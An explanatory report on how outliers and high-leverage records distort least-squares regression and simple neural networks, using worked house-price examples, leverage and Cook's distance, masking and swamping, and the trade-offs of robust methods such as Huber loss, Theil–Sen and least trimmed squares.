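# Outliers in regression and neural networks, and how they distort automated decisions

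## What is an outlier, and how does a model learn from data?

An outlier is a data point that lies far from the rest of the data. It may be a mistake, such as a price typed with a missing zero, or an accurate record of something rare, such as the sale of a mansion in a town of small houses. Outliers matter because a statistical model calculates its parameters from past data and then uses them to make predictions about new people, objects and situations. Regression, the family of methods that predict a quantity, is now used in clinical risk scores, demand forecasts and software that locates objects in images.

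In this report, a record is a data point used to build a model, and a case is a person, object or situation that the finished model is used to judge. Either can be an outlier. An outlier among the records can make a model less accurate on ordinary cases. If a case is itself an outlier, the model can get it wrong even when it is right about nearly all others.

### Fitting a line by least squares

Suppose a valuer wants to estimate the sale price of a house from its floor area. The simplest model is a straight line:

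price = b + w × area

Here w, the slope or weight, is the extra price per square metre, and b, the intercept, sets the height of the line. Real prices scatter, so no line passes through every sale, and the valuer needs a rule for choosing among lines. The usual rule, least squares, chooses the b and w that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the observed price minus the price on the line. This sum is an example of a loss, which is a measure of how badly a model fits its data.

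Squaring treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but it gives large errors disproportionate weight. An error twice as large counts four times as much, and one ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. *Linear Regression*, in the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows the effect with invented numbers. It places twenty points exactly on the line y = 2x, for x from 1 to 20, then changes the sixth outcome from 12 to 10,000, as a typing error might. This raises the slope of the least-squares line through the origin from 2.00 to 22.88.

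The slope jumps because the steeper line has a smaller sum of squared residuals. At the old slope, nineteen records have a residual of zero and the bad one has a residual of 9,988, whose square is nearly 99.8 million. Raising the slope to 22.88 reduces the bad record's square by about 2.49 million and adds about 1.24 million across the other nineteen. The steeper line is therefore the least-squares line, although it is wrong for every sound record and still misses the bad one by more than 9,800.

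The same thing happens when one number, instead of a line, has to represent a set of measurements. The number with the smallest sum of squared errors is the mean. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of one length, ranging from 6.25 to 6.34, with a mean of 6.29. Recording 6.31 as 63.1 moves the mean to 17.65, far from all five values.

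Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805 as a way to work out the orbits of comets from imprecise sightings. Four years later, Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that it gives the most probable fit when measurement errors follow a bell curve. Very large errors almost never occur under a bell curve. At five standard deviations from the centre, the curve is only about four millionths of its peak height. A line that leaves one record very far away is then probably wrong, and moving the line a long way towards that record is the right response. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption for careful readings from one instrument, but it fails for data that contain typing errors or genuine extremes such as mansions.

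### Neural networks in brief

A neural network extends the same idea. Loe, Murray and Wu (2026) explain to statisticians in *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* that a network's weights are slopes, its "biases" are intercepts, and a regression line is a network with a single node. Larger networks arrange many nodes in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds an intercept and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most popular function, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear model, as Dive into Deep Learning proves.

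For house prices, one ReLU node is enough to put a bend in the line:

price = 2 × area + 3 × max(0, area − 200)

With prices in thousands of dollars and areas in square metres, this model predicts a price of $2,000 per square metre up to 200 m² and $5,000 for each square metre beyond that. Only houses above 200 m² provide information about the number 3. A large network has many such bends, in as many directions as it has inputs.

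No formula gives the best weights for a network like this, so training proceeds by small steps. The computer starts with initial weights, makes predictions for a batch of records and measures the loss. It then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process many times. In the simplest network, a straight line fitted with squared loss, the amount a record changes the slope at each step is proportional to its error multiplied by its input value, so records with a large error or an extreme input value change the slope most.

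A network with many weights can match its training records closely and still predict badly on new ones. Developers guard against this by keeping some records out of training and measuring the loss on those. Loe and colleagues add that a network, unlike an ordinary regression, can give the same predictions with different sets of weights, and that the software normally reports only the predictions. An analyst who fits a line can also examine and question its slope.

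### Errors, rare truths and unusual positions

*What are outliers in the data?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, defines an outlier as an observation at an abnormal distance from the others, and leaves it to the analyst to decide what is abnormal. One common rule takes the range covered by the middle half of the values and marks any value that lies outside it by more than 1.5 times its width. In NIST's example of 90 numbers, the upper limit is 1,211, so the largest value, 1,441, is an outlier. A stricter version, for extreme outliers, uses three times the width. This raises the upper limit to 1,679.75, and none of the 90 numbers is an extreme outlier.

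An outlier's distance from the rest of the data doesn't reveal its cause. Rousseeuw and Hubert list errors, exceptional circumstances and membership of a different population as possible causes. They illustrate the last with a cluster of 47 stars, in which four giant stars lie far from the pattern that most of the stars follow. The measurements of the giants are correct, but giants are a different kind of star.

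House sales can include both sorts of outlier. *Ames Iowa*, by De Cock, describes a teaching data set of 2,930 sales in Ames, Iowa, and its notes list five outliers on a plot of price against living area. Three were partial sales of new homes, whose prices probably do not reflect market value. The other two were very large houses that sold at roughly appropriate prices. All five houses were larger than 4,000 square feet, so floor area alone would not separate the misleading records from the sound ones.

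How to treat such records depends on what the model is for. De Cock tells students never to discard data merely because they don't match expectations, especially in research, but advises anyone building a tool for the "typical" sale to drop foreclosures and sales within a family. Diez, Çetinkaya-Rundel and Barr (2019), in *Types of Outliers in Linear Regression*, are warier of removal, and point out that a financial firm that ignored the largest market swings would soon go bankrupt. NIST suggests asking whether similar values are likely to occur again, which seems the most useful test. A typing error holds no information about the next house, but an analyst who deletes a genuine mansion leaves the model with no data for predicting the next mansion.

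A record can also be unusual in its position, meaning its inputs, or in its outcome. A 120 m² house that sold for $900,000 in a town of cheap houses has an ordinary position and an unusual outcome. A 400 m² mansion has an unusual position whatever it sold for. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Outliers and High Leverage Points* uses "outlier" only for unusual outcomes, while Diez and colleagues apply it to any point far from the cloud, which is the sense used from here on. A record's position determines its leverage, which is how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself. That pull does no harm when the record agrees with the general pattern, and Rousseeuw and Hubert call such records good leverage points because they make the fit more accurate. With several inputs, a position can be unusual even though each input is ordinary, as with a small house that has six bathrooms. Engineers often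 call such cases corner cases.

### Odd records and odd cases

Both problems appear in an invented town where five ordinary houses of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 m² sold for exactly $2,000 per square metre. Large houses there follow the bent price formula above, so a 400 m² mansion is worth $1.4 million. The table gives the valuations from three least-squares lines. The first is fitted to only the five ordinary sales. The other two also include the mansion, the second with its price mistyped as $140,000 and the third with the correct price.

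| House | True value ($000) | Ordinary sales only | Mansion added, price mistyped | Mansion added, price correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | 160 | 160 | 243 | 85 |
| 120 m² | 240 | 240 | 234 | 246 |
| 160 m² | 320 | 320 | 225 | 407 |
| 400 m² | 1,400 | 800 | 172 | 1,371 |

With the mistyped price, the line slopes downwards and gives the largest ordinary house a lower value than the smallest. A single typing error has produced wrong valuations for people who have nothing to do with the mansion. Even with the correct price, the 80 m² house loses nearly half its value, because a single straight line cannot fit both the ordinary houses and the mansion. Checking the data for errors would not have prevented this loss, since the price is correct.

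A house in Wasatch County, Utah, had a similar effect on its neighbours in 2019, through a tax formula rather than a fitted model. The house was worth $302,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *The $1M typo*, but it was overvalued by more than $987 million on the tax roll. The assessor first blamed a phone dropped on a keyboard; the county later attributed the error to a database transfer. A county official told the local station KPCW that tax authorities in the county start from the sum they need and divide it among owners according to taxable value. The house appeared to account for a large share of that sum, so everyone else's rate fell. According to Wasatch County's *Tax Error Information* (2020), the average bill was $194 too low, and five public bodies collected about $6 million too little. The school district bore $4.4 million of the shortfall. The error entered the system in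 May, but the county clerk didn't notice it until October, when it was too late to change the rates.

The odd case appears in the first set of valuations, which come from the line fitted only to ordinary sales. That line values all five ordinary houses exactly but undervalues the mansion by $600,000, because the training data included no sales showing that prices climb faster above 200 m². The whole error falls on the mansion's owner. An analyst could not trace it to a faulty record, because every record in the training data is correct.

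Software for finding unusual data makes the same distinction. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the documentation of the widely used programming library scikit-learn, uses the term "outlier detection" when the training data already contain odd records, and "novelty detection" when the training data are clean and the task is to decide whether a new observation belongs with them. It also notes that novelties may form a dense cluster. If a builder puts up thirty mansions after the valuer has fitted the line, all thirty are novelties, even if mansions are common in the town by then.

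A more flexible model changes which cases a bad record harms. Suppose we replace the straight line with the bent one and let least squares set the number in front of the bend. The model fits all six sales exactly with either the correct or the mistyped mansion price, but the mistyped price changes that number from 3 to −3.3. Every ordinary house keeps its proper value, while the next 400 m² mansion on the market is valued at $140,000. The bad record now harms only the cases that resemble it, so a check on ordinary houses would find nothing wrong.

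## How can one data point tilt a regression line?

A single record can tilt a least-squares line if its position is far from the others and its outcome breaks their pattern. Six records are enough to show how. Five lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The sixth is at x = 15 and has an outcome of 0, where the pattern of the other five would give 15. Without the sixth record, the least-squares line is y = x. With it, the line becomes

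y = 3.27 − 0.15x

The slope has fallen from 1 to slightly below zero. The line y = x still passes through five of the six records, but it misses the sixth by 15, so its sum of squared residuals is 225. The tilted line passes through none of the records, but its sum is only 14.4.

The formula for the slope shows how much depends on the sixth record's position:

slope = sum of (x − mean x) × y, divided by Sxx

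Sxx is the sum of the squared distances between the x values and their mean. The mean here is 5, so Sxx is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 100 = 130, and 100 of that comes from the sixth record. The slope formula multiplies each outcome by (x − mean x)/Sxx, which for the sixth record is 10/130, or 0.077. An outcome of 15 would have left the slope at 1, and each unit below 15 lowers the slope by 0.077. The recorded outcome is 15 units lower, which reduces the slope by 1.15, to −0.15.

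### Leverage

Tilting a line moves it much further at its ends than near the middle of the data. Adding the sixth record lowers the line by 14 at x = 15, but moves it by no more than 2.5 between x = 1 and x = 5.

Leverage, written h, puts a number on this effect of position. For a line with one input and n records, the formula is

h = 1/n + (x − mean x)²/Sxx

The fitted value at any record's position is a weighted average of the record's own outcome and the prediction from a line fitted to the other records. Leverage is the weight on the record's own outcome. The sixth record has a leverage of 1/6 + 100/130 = 0.936, while the other five have leverages between 0.17 and 0.29. At x = 15, the line fitted to the other records predicts 15 and the recorded outcome is 0, so the fitted value is 0.936 × 0 + 0.064 × 15 = 0.96.

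Penn State's *Influential Points*, a chapter of an online regression course, explains that leverages always add up to the number of coefficients in the model. A line has two coefficients, so with n records the average leverage is 2/n. Analysts commonly check any record whose leverage is more than two or three times the average. With six records the average is 0.33, and the sixth record's leverage is more than twice that. Three times the average is 1, which no leverage can exceed, so the three-times threshold could never flag a record in a data set this small.

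The formula for h doesn't include the outcome, so the sixth record would still have a leverage of 0.94 if its outcome were 15. It would then be a good leverage point, because it fits the pattern of the other records. It would raise Sxx from 10 to 130 and, with the same amount of noise in the outcomes, make the estimated slope about 3.6 times as precise. Rousseeuw and Hubert call a record that breaks the pattern, like the one at (15, 0), a bad leverage point.

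Adding more ordinary records weakens a bad leverage point if that point stays where it is. With a hundred copies of each of the five ordinary records, adding (15, 0) lowers the slope only to 0.84. A record much further out can still largely determine the slope, even in a large data set. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 records scattered around a line with a slope of −1, then added one record at x = 1,000,000 and y = 1,000,000. The slope for all 1,001 records was nearly +1.

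### Why an influential record can look well fitted

In the six-record example, the record furthest from the line is a good one, so the obvious way to look for a bad record, by its distance from the line, finds the wrong one.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.12 | −2.12 | 0.29 | −2.98 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 0.24 | −1.26 | 0.05 |
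| 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.65 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 1.63 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.94 | −15.00 | 29.20 |

The sixth record has a residual of −0.96, which is smaller in size than the residuals at x = 1, 4 and 5. The explanation is a second formula:

residual = (1 − h) × leave-one-out residual

A record's leave-one-out residual is its distance from a line fitted to all the other records. For the sixth record it is 0 − 15 = −15, and multiplying by 1 − 0.936 gives −0.96, its residual from the line fitted to all the records. Including the record moves the line so close to it that its residual shrinks to about 6% of the leave-one-out value. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the far record lies two million units from the line through the others, but the same formula gives it a residual of about 0.002.

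Cleaning the data by residual size can therefore do harm. Suppose an analyst deletes the record with the largest residual, refits the line and repeats. The record at x = 5 goes first. Removing it doesn't change the slope, because it lies at the mean of x and so has zero weight in the slope formula. The records at x = 4, 3 and 2 go next. The final line passes through the only two records left, one sound record and the outlier.

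Statisticians often divide each residual by an estimate of its own standard deviation, which takes leverage into account, and treat a result beyond 3 in either direction as an outlier. This "studentised" residual is −2 for the sixth record. That is the largest of the six in size, but it is also the largest possible with six records and two coefficients, so no record could reach a cut-off of 3. Estimating the noise without the suspect record works better. Penn State gives an example with three records near a rising line and a fourth at x = 10, far below it. The fourth record's ordinary residual is only −0.42, the second smallest in size, but its leave-one-out residual is −14, and its studentised residual is −19.8 when the estimate of the noise excludes it.

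Some bad leverage points are easier to detect than this one. Another Penn State example has 20 ordinary records and one outlier with a leverage of 0.31. The outlier's residual is still 69% of its leave-one-out residual, and it stands out clearly. A record's residual shrinks severely only as its leverage approaches 1, which happens when that record accounts for most of the spread in x.

### Measuring influence

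Influence is the amount by which a result changes when a record is removed. For the slope, an analyst can calculate it without refitting the line:

slope with the record − slope without it = (x − mean x)/Sxx × residual/(1 − h)

For the sixth record, this is 0.077 × (−0.96/0.064) = 0.077 × (−15) = −1.15, which is the slope's drop from 1 to −0.15. The formula multiplies the distance from the centre by the leave-one-out residual, so the slope does not change if either is zero.

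Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the influence function, a popular approximation based on giving a record slightly less weight, leaves out the division by 1 − h even in linear regression. The approximation is least accurate for the records that matter most. For the sixth record, it gives an effect of −0.07 instead of −1.15. The record at x = 1 would then seem nearly as important, with an effect of 0.07 in the other direction.

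Cook's distance measures the effect of removing a record on all the fitted values at once. R. Dennis Cook, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, proposed it in 1977. It adds up the squared changes in the fitted values and divides by p times the mean squared error (MSE), which is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. An equivalent formula needs only the original fit:

D = residual²/(p × MSE) × h/(1 − h)²

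The MSE in the example is 14.42/4 = 3.61, so the sixth record's Cook's distance is 0.925/(2 × 3.61) × 0.936/0.0041, or about 29. According to Penn State, the usual guidelines are that a record with a value above 0.5 deserves investigation and one with a value above 1 is quite likely to be influential.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, suggested comparing the change in the coefficients after removing a record with the statistical uncertainty of the fit. A confidence region is a range of coefficients reasonably compatible with the data, and a 95% region is wider than a 50% one. Cook thought there might be cause for concern if removing a record moved the coefficients to the edge of the 50% region, and that in an uncomplicated analysis, removing any one record would leave them well within the 10% region. Removing the sixth record moves the coefficients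 to the edge of the 99.6% region.

An extreme position can raise a record's Cook's distance as much as an extreme outcome can. Cook gives the example of one record with a studentised residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9, and another with a residual of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. The first looks well fitted and the second looks like a gross error, but their Cook's distances are equal. Cook also examined a well-known set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The most influential year was 1951, though it had neither the largest studentised residual nor the highest leverage. Its figures may have been unusual because it was the first full year of the Korean War.

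Single records that tilt a regression line occur in published research. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) examines the relation between head length and the length of the tarsus, a leg bone, in 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows. With all the birds, the slope was 0.011 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing one bird raised it to 0.219, more than seven times its standard error. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that this bird's two measurements were swapped, since both would be ordinary if swapped back. Huang and colleagues took a random tenth of the same data and added wing and beak length to the regression. Removing one bird changed the coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40. Huang and colleagues are less sure of the cause and say the record might be a typing mistake, a bird of another species or a correct measurement.

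A large Cook's distance cannot answer that question. It identifies a record for the analyst to investigate. Penn State recommends running the analysis with and without a doubtful record and reporting both results.

### An outlier in the middle

An extreme outcome near the centre of the x values has a different effect. Suppose the sixth record is at x = 3 instead of x = 15, and again lies 15 below the line, at (3, −12). The mean of x is now 3, so the record's distance from the mean is zero and the deletion formula gives no change in slope. The new line is

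y = x − 2.5

The error of 15 is shared among six records, so every prediction falls by 2.5. The slope doesn't change because the record is at the midpoint, with equal amounts of data on either side. The record's leverage is only 1/6, so its residual is still five-sixths of its leave-one-out residual. This puts it 12.5 below the line, where it is easy to find.

However, the record's Cook's distance is 0.4, below the guideline of 0.5, because the record has added so much to the mean squared error that the shift looks small in comparison. For a model that sets prices or grants, a uniform error of 2.5 on outcomes between 1 and 5 would be serious, so a low Cook's distance doesn't guarantee that a record is harmless.

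Penn State compares the possibilities by adding different records, one at a time, to the same 20, whose slope is 5.12.

| Record added | Leverage | Residual | New slope | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 40): central position, high outcome | 0.05 | 16.9 | 5.04 | 0.36 |
| (14, 68): far out, close to the pattern | 0.36 | −3.5 | 4.93 | 0.70 |
| (13, 15): far out, well below the pattern | 0.31 | −36.7 | 3.32 | 4.05 |

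Only the record at (13, 15) changes the slope substantially, although its leverage is lower than that of the harmless record at (14, 68). The central outlier has little effect on the slope, but it more than triples the mean squared error, from 6.7 to 22.2. This makes the estimated uncertainty of every prediction much larger than the other 20 records justify.

### How outliers hide one another

Every measure so far removes one record at a time, which works for a lone outlier but can fail when there are two. Suppose someone enters the sixth record twice, so that the data contain five ordinary records and two copies of (15, 0). The slope with both copies is −0.19. Removing one copy changes it only to −0.15, while removing both brings it back to 1.

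Each copy appears to have almost no influence on its own, because the other holds the line in place when it is removed. This effect, called masking, hides both copies from all the usual checks in the example. Each copy has a residual of −0.50 and a leverage of 0.48, which is less than twice the average. Each has a Cook's distance of about 0.075, down from 29 for the single record. Removing one copy keeps the line within the 10% confidence region, which Cook regarded as a sign of an uncomplicated analysis.

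The sound records now look worse than the bad ones, with Cook's distances of 0.43 at x = 1 and 0.24 at x = 5. Statisticians call this swamping. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes it as a distorted fit making regular observations appear anomalous. An analyst who deletes the most suspicious record will therefore delete a correct one.

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for identical copies. If there are c of them and each has leverage h, removing all of them has

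c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With c = 2 and h = 0.483, the result is about 31, which matches the change in slope of 1.19 against 0.038. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Since the copies share their leverage, none of them can have more than 1/c, and ten copies of a wildly misplaced record would each have a leverage of 0.1 or less. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes the same problem in groups of high-leverage outliers, where each record can have a small leverage and a residual close to zero.

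Outliers can mask each other without being exact copies. One of Penn State's data sets relates the risk of infection in 112 US hospitals to the average length of a patient's stay. Two hospitals have very long stays but no correspondingly high infection risk, and they tilt the line towards themselves. Their studentised residuals are about −1.5, well within the normal range, and leaving out either hospital barely changes its residual because the other is still in the data. Both have high leverage, however, so a check on position flags them. Huang and colleagues proved that as two outliers at the same x value move further out together, the effect of removing either one alone shrinks to zero, even when removing both would change the slope substantially.

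The records also don't have to be close together. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five records, where the three whose joint removal changes the slope most do not include the record with the largest individual influence. Removing records reduces the remaining spread in x, so each later removal can have a greater effect than it would have had at the start. An analyst could test pairs, triples and larger groups, but the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. Robust methods instead limit the influence of outliers while fitting the line, so that the bad records keep their large residuals.

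### Several inputs

With one input, a plot of the data would immediately show both (15, 0) and its copy as outliers. Most models have several inputs, and a point can then have high leverage because its combination of values is unusual, like the small house with six bathrooms.

Suppose the outcome is the average of two inputs, x and z. Five records have equal values of both, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and correct outcomes of 1 to 5. A sixth record has x = 2 and z = 4. Each value is well within the usual range, but the combination is new. Its correct outcome is 3, and someone records it as 0. Least squares then gives

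prediction = 2x − z

The correct formula is 0.5x + 0.5z. Both formulas fit the five ordinary records, because both give the right answer whenever x and z are equal. Only the sixth record determines how the model splits the weight between x and z, so its leverage is exactly 1 and the model reproduces its outcome, whatever that outcome is. All six residuals are zero. The sixth record's Cook's distance is undefined, because removing the record leaves no unique fit to compare with.

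Inputs rarely match this exactly in real data, but closely related ones come near it and can give an unusual combination a leverage just below 1. Floor area and number of rooms might be one such pair, and age and years of work experience another. For any number of inputs, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X is a table with one row per record, one column per input and a column of ones for the intercept. This calculation detects unusual combinations that a check of each column would miss. Plots of two inputs at a time are less dependable, because twenty inputs produce 190 pairs and a combination that is odd only across three or more inputs may not show up in any of them.

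### Who gets the wrong predictions

In the two-input example, the model still predicts correctly when x and z are equal, but not when they differ. It predicts 6 for x = 4 and z = 2, and −3 for x = 1 and z = 5, when both predictions should be 3.

In the original example, the record at (15, 0) makes predictions worse for the ordinary cases. The tilted line crosses y = x at about 2.8, so it overestimates cases below that point and underestimates those above it. The prediction is 3.12 instead of 1 for a case at x = 1, and 2.50 instead of 5 for a case at x = 5. The lower case now ranks above the higher one, which would matter to anyone using the predictions to rank applicants or set priorities. If the outcome of 0 was a typing error, a new case at x = 15 has the largest error, with a prediction of 0.96 instead of 15. If the outcome was correct, the prediction for a similar case is fairly accurate,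 but those for the ordinary cases are still worse.

A check on average accuracy could easily miss the damage because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. Across the five ordinary cases, the average prediction is 2.81, close to the true average of 3.

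## What do robust methods fix, and what do they cost?

A robust method limits how far outliers can move a fitted model. The simplest example is the median, the middle value of a sorted list. A single typing error among the five length measurements moved their mean far outside the true range, but their median would stay within it. Limiting the effect of outliers on a regression line is harder, because a record can distort the line through unusual inputs as well as an unusual outcome.

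### Softening the loss

Least absolute deviations minimizes the total size of the residuals instead of the sum of their squares, so an error ten times as large counts only ten times as much. This is enough to handle an extreme outcome when the record's input is in the middle of the data. In the six-record example, a bad record at (3, −12) lowered the whole least-squares line by 2.5, but least absolute deviations gives y = x exactly.

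With the bad record at (15, 0), however, least absolute deviations does worse than least squares. Its line is

y = 3.75 − 0.25x

The slope is even lower than the −0.15 from least squares. To see why, suppose we tilt the correct line, y = x, downwards around (3, 3). For each unit of slope lost, the residuals of the ordinary records grow by 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6 in total. The bad record is 12 units to the right of the pivot, so its residual shrinks by 12 and the overall total falls. This comparison depends on the bad record's horizontal position, not on the size of its error. If the record were at x = 8, tilting would increase the total, and the method would return y = x whatever the outcome was. Least squares would give a slope of −0.08 for a bad record at (8, 0).

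The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. Huber's loss is squared for small residuals and grows in a straight line for large ones. For a residual r and a chosen threshold k, it is

½r² if |r| ≤ k

k|r| − ½k² if |r| > k

Under Huber's loss, a record's pull on the line grows with its residual up to k and then stays constant. With k = 1.5, the bad record at (3, −12) lowers the line by only 0.3. With the bad record at (15, 0), the slope is still −0.17, because the record pulls the line to within 0.7 of itself and so its residual stays below k. In that case, Huber's loss limits the pull of only two records, those at x = 1 and x = 5, and both are correct.

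The same thing happens in larger, noisier data sets. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) scattered 30 good records around a line with a slope of 1 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones far to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method gave almost the same line. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good records.

### The breakdown point

A method's breakdown point is the smallest share of records that could move its estimate arbitrarily far if they were replaced with arbitrary values. One record is enough for least squares, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n records, which statisticians round to 0%. The median reaches the highest possible breakdown point, about 50%. Beyond that, nobody could tell the good data from the bad.

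Least absolute deviations and Huber's loss both have a breakdown point of 0%, because a single record with an extreme enough x value can determine the slope. Both methods do much better than this worst case when the x values are trustworthy. In *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and their Breakdown Points*, He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988) studied least absolute deviations when only the outcomes can be wrong. For a line through the origin with evenly spaced x values, the method can tolerate bad outcomes in about 29% of the records, even if they are the records with the most leverage. A researcher can avoid extreme x values when designing a laboratory experiment, but an analyst working with house sales or benefit claims can't choose the x values.

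Some methods also give less weight to records whose inputs are far from the rest. Rousseeuw notes that the methods of this kind in use in 1984 had a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. That limit is a third for a straight line but less than 5% for a model with twenty inputs and an intercept.

### Medians of slopes and trimmed fits

The Theil–Sen method draws a line through every pair of records and takes the median of the slopes. The six records in the example make 15 pairs. The ten pairs of ordinary records all have a slope of 1, and the five pairs that include (15, 0) have slopes between −0.5 and −0.07, so the median is 1. The intercept is the median of y − slope × x, which is 0, so the method recovers y = x.

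Theil–Sen works as long as more than half of the pairs of records are clean. If a share e of the records is bad, the share of clean pairs in a large data set is about (1 − e)², which falls to one half when e is 29.3%. That is the method's breakdown point for a line with one input. Extensions to several inputs have lower breakdown points.

Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw also introduced, leaves out the worst-fitting records. For each candidate line, it adds up only the h smallest squared residuals, then chooses the line with the lowest total. Setting h to just over half the number of records gives a breakdown point of nearly 50%. If five of six records lie on the line y = x and h = 4, that line has a total of zero.

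Trimming during the fit avoids the problem in the six-record example, where deleting the records with the largest least-squares residuals removed good ones. Least trimmed squares scores each line only on the h records it fits best, so the method can choose a line that is far from the bad record.

The table compares the methods on the six records and on the harder version with two copies of (15, 0), which masked each other. Huber's threshold is 1.5 throughout.

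| Method | Breakdown point | Slope with one bad record | Slope with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0% | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Least absolute deviations | 0% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Huber's loss | 0% | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Theil–Sen | 29.3% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Least trimmed squares | up to 50% | 1 | 1 |

With two copies, ten of the slopes are correct and ten are wrong, so the Theil–Sen median falls halfway between a correct slope and a wrong one. Least trimmed squares still gives y = x, and both copies have residuals of −15, which makes them easy to find.

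Rousseeuw tested this use of robust fits on 20 records of wood samples, with five inputs each, after replacing four of the records with outliers. Only one least-squares residual stood out, and it belonged to a sound record. The residuals from least median of squares, a close relative of least trimmed squares that minimizes the median squared residual, clearly showed all four outliers.

### Precision, computation and tuning

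Robust methods lose some precision when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this by a method's efficiency, the share of the data that the best method would need for the same precision. *A survey of robust statistics* (Morgenthaler, 2007) gives the median an efficiency of 64% for data that follow a bell curve, so the median of 100 readings is about as precise as the mean of 64. Huber's loss, with k set to 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, has an efficiency of about 96%.

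Least trimmed squares with h at about half the records has an efficiency of only 7%, so it needs about fourteen times as much clean data as least squares for the same precision. Least median of squares is worse in large samples, because halving its typical error takes eight times as many records instead of the usual four. Rousseeuw recommends using the robust fit as a first step. The analyst estimates the noise from its residuals, drops records whose residuals are more than three or four times that estimate, and runs least squares on the rest. Rousseeuw reports that a similar two-step method, which reduces weights smoothly, has an efficiency of more than 95%. Lost precision is therefore a weak reason to avoid robust methods.

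Computation is a more serious obstacle. An exact trimmed fit has to find the best subset of h records. There are 15 subsets of four among six records, but about 10²⁹ subsets of 51 among a hundred. When the model is a simple line, algorithms can avoid checking every subset, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a comment published with Morgenthaler's survey, Ricardo Maronna and Víctor Yohai write that the exact optimum for many such methods usually can't be computed in practice with more than two parameters. Programs instead start from a rough robust fit and improve it step by step. Maronna and Yohai found that a good starting point can lead to a less biased answer than the exact optimum, so the approximation may do little harm. A poor starting point can still lead to a bad fit.

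Theorists have made progress on models with many inputs. They usually assume that an adversary may corrupt a share ε of the records in any way, inputs included, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) recounts that a 2020 method achieved the best possible error, proportional to σε, with about d/ε² records for d inputs, but its running time grew exponentially. The running time of a 2019 method grew far more slowly, as a polynomial, and its error was close to the best possible, but it needed about d²/ε² records. With 100 inputs and 5% corruption, the 2020 method needs about 40,000 records and the 2019 method about 4 million, ignoring constant factors. The 2026 paper presents an algorithm for inputs that follow a bell curve. In favourable cases, its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data.

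*Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (2025) cites a polynomial-time method that needs only about d/ε² records and keeps the error proportional to σε, as long as ε is below a small constant. These results show that robust regression with many inputs is feasible in principle, but they rely on assumptions about how the sound records are distributed, which real data on people or houses may not satisfy. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) shows that computation can also be a barrier in one setting where only the outcomes are corrupted.

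A breakdown point of 50% also protects less than it seems to when errors affect single entries instead of whole rows. Maronna and Yohai give the example of a table with 100 columns in which each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong. About 63% of the rows then contain at least one error, too many for any method that treats whole rows as good or bad to be reliable. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* addresses this kind of corruption.

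The analyst also has to choose k, h or the cut-off for discarding a record. Lowering h protects against more bad records but uses less of the data. Morgenthaler regards the robustness criteria as equally defensible, and says that the lack of a new standard has not helped robust methods gain acceptance. Two careful analysts can therefore fit different robust lines to the same data. Least squares involves no such choice, which may help explain why it remains the default.

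### When the outlier is the finding

The main drawback of robust methods is that they can discount an outlier that is correct. In the invented town with five ordinary houses and one mansion, Theil–Sen and least trimmed squares both value every house at $2,000 per square metre, whether the mansion's price is mistyped as $140,000 or correctly entered as $1.4 million. This protects the owners of ordinary houses in both cases, but it undervalues the next 400 m² mansion by $600,000, even when the data include the correct price of such a house.

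Anthony Atkinson, Marco Riani and Andrea Cerioli raise a similar problem in another comment on Morgenthaler's survey. Analysts often transform data, for example by taking logarithms, so that a simple model fits. The extreme observations show which transformation is right, and a robust method that gives them little weight can lose that information.

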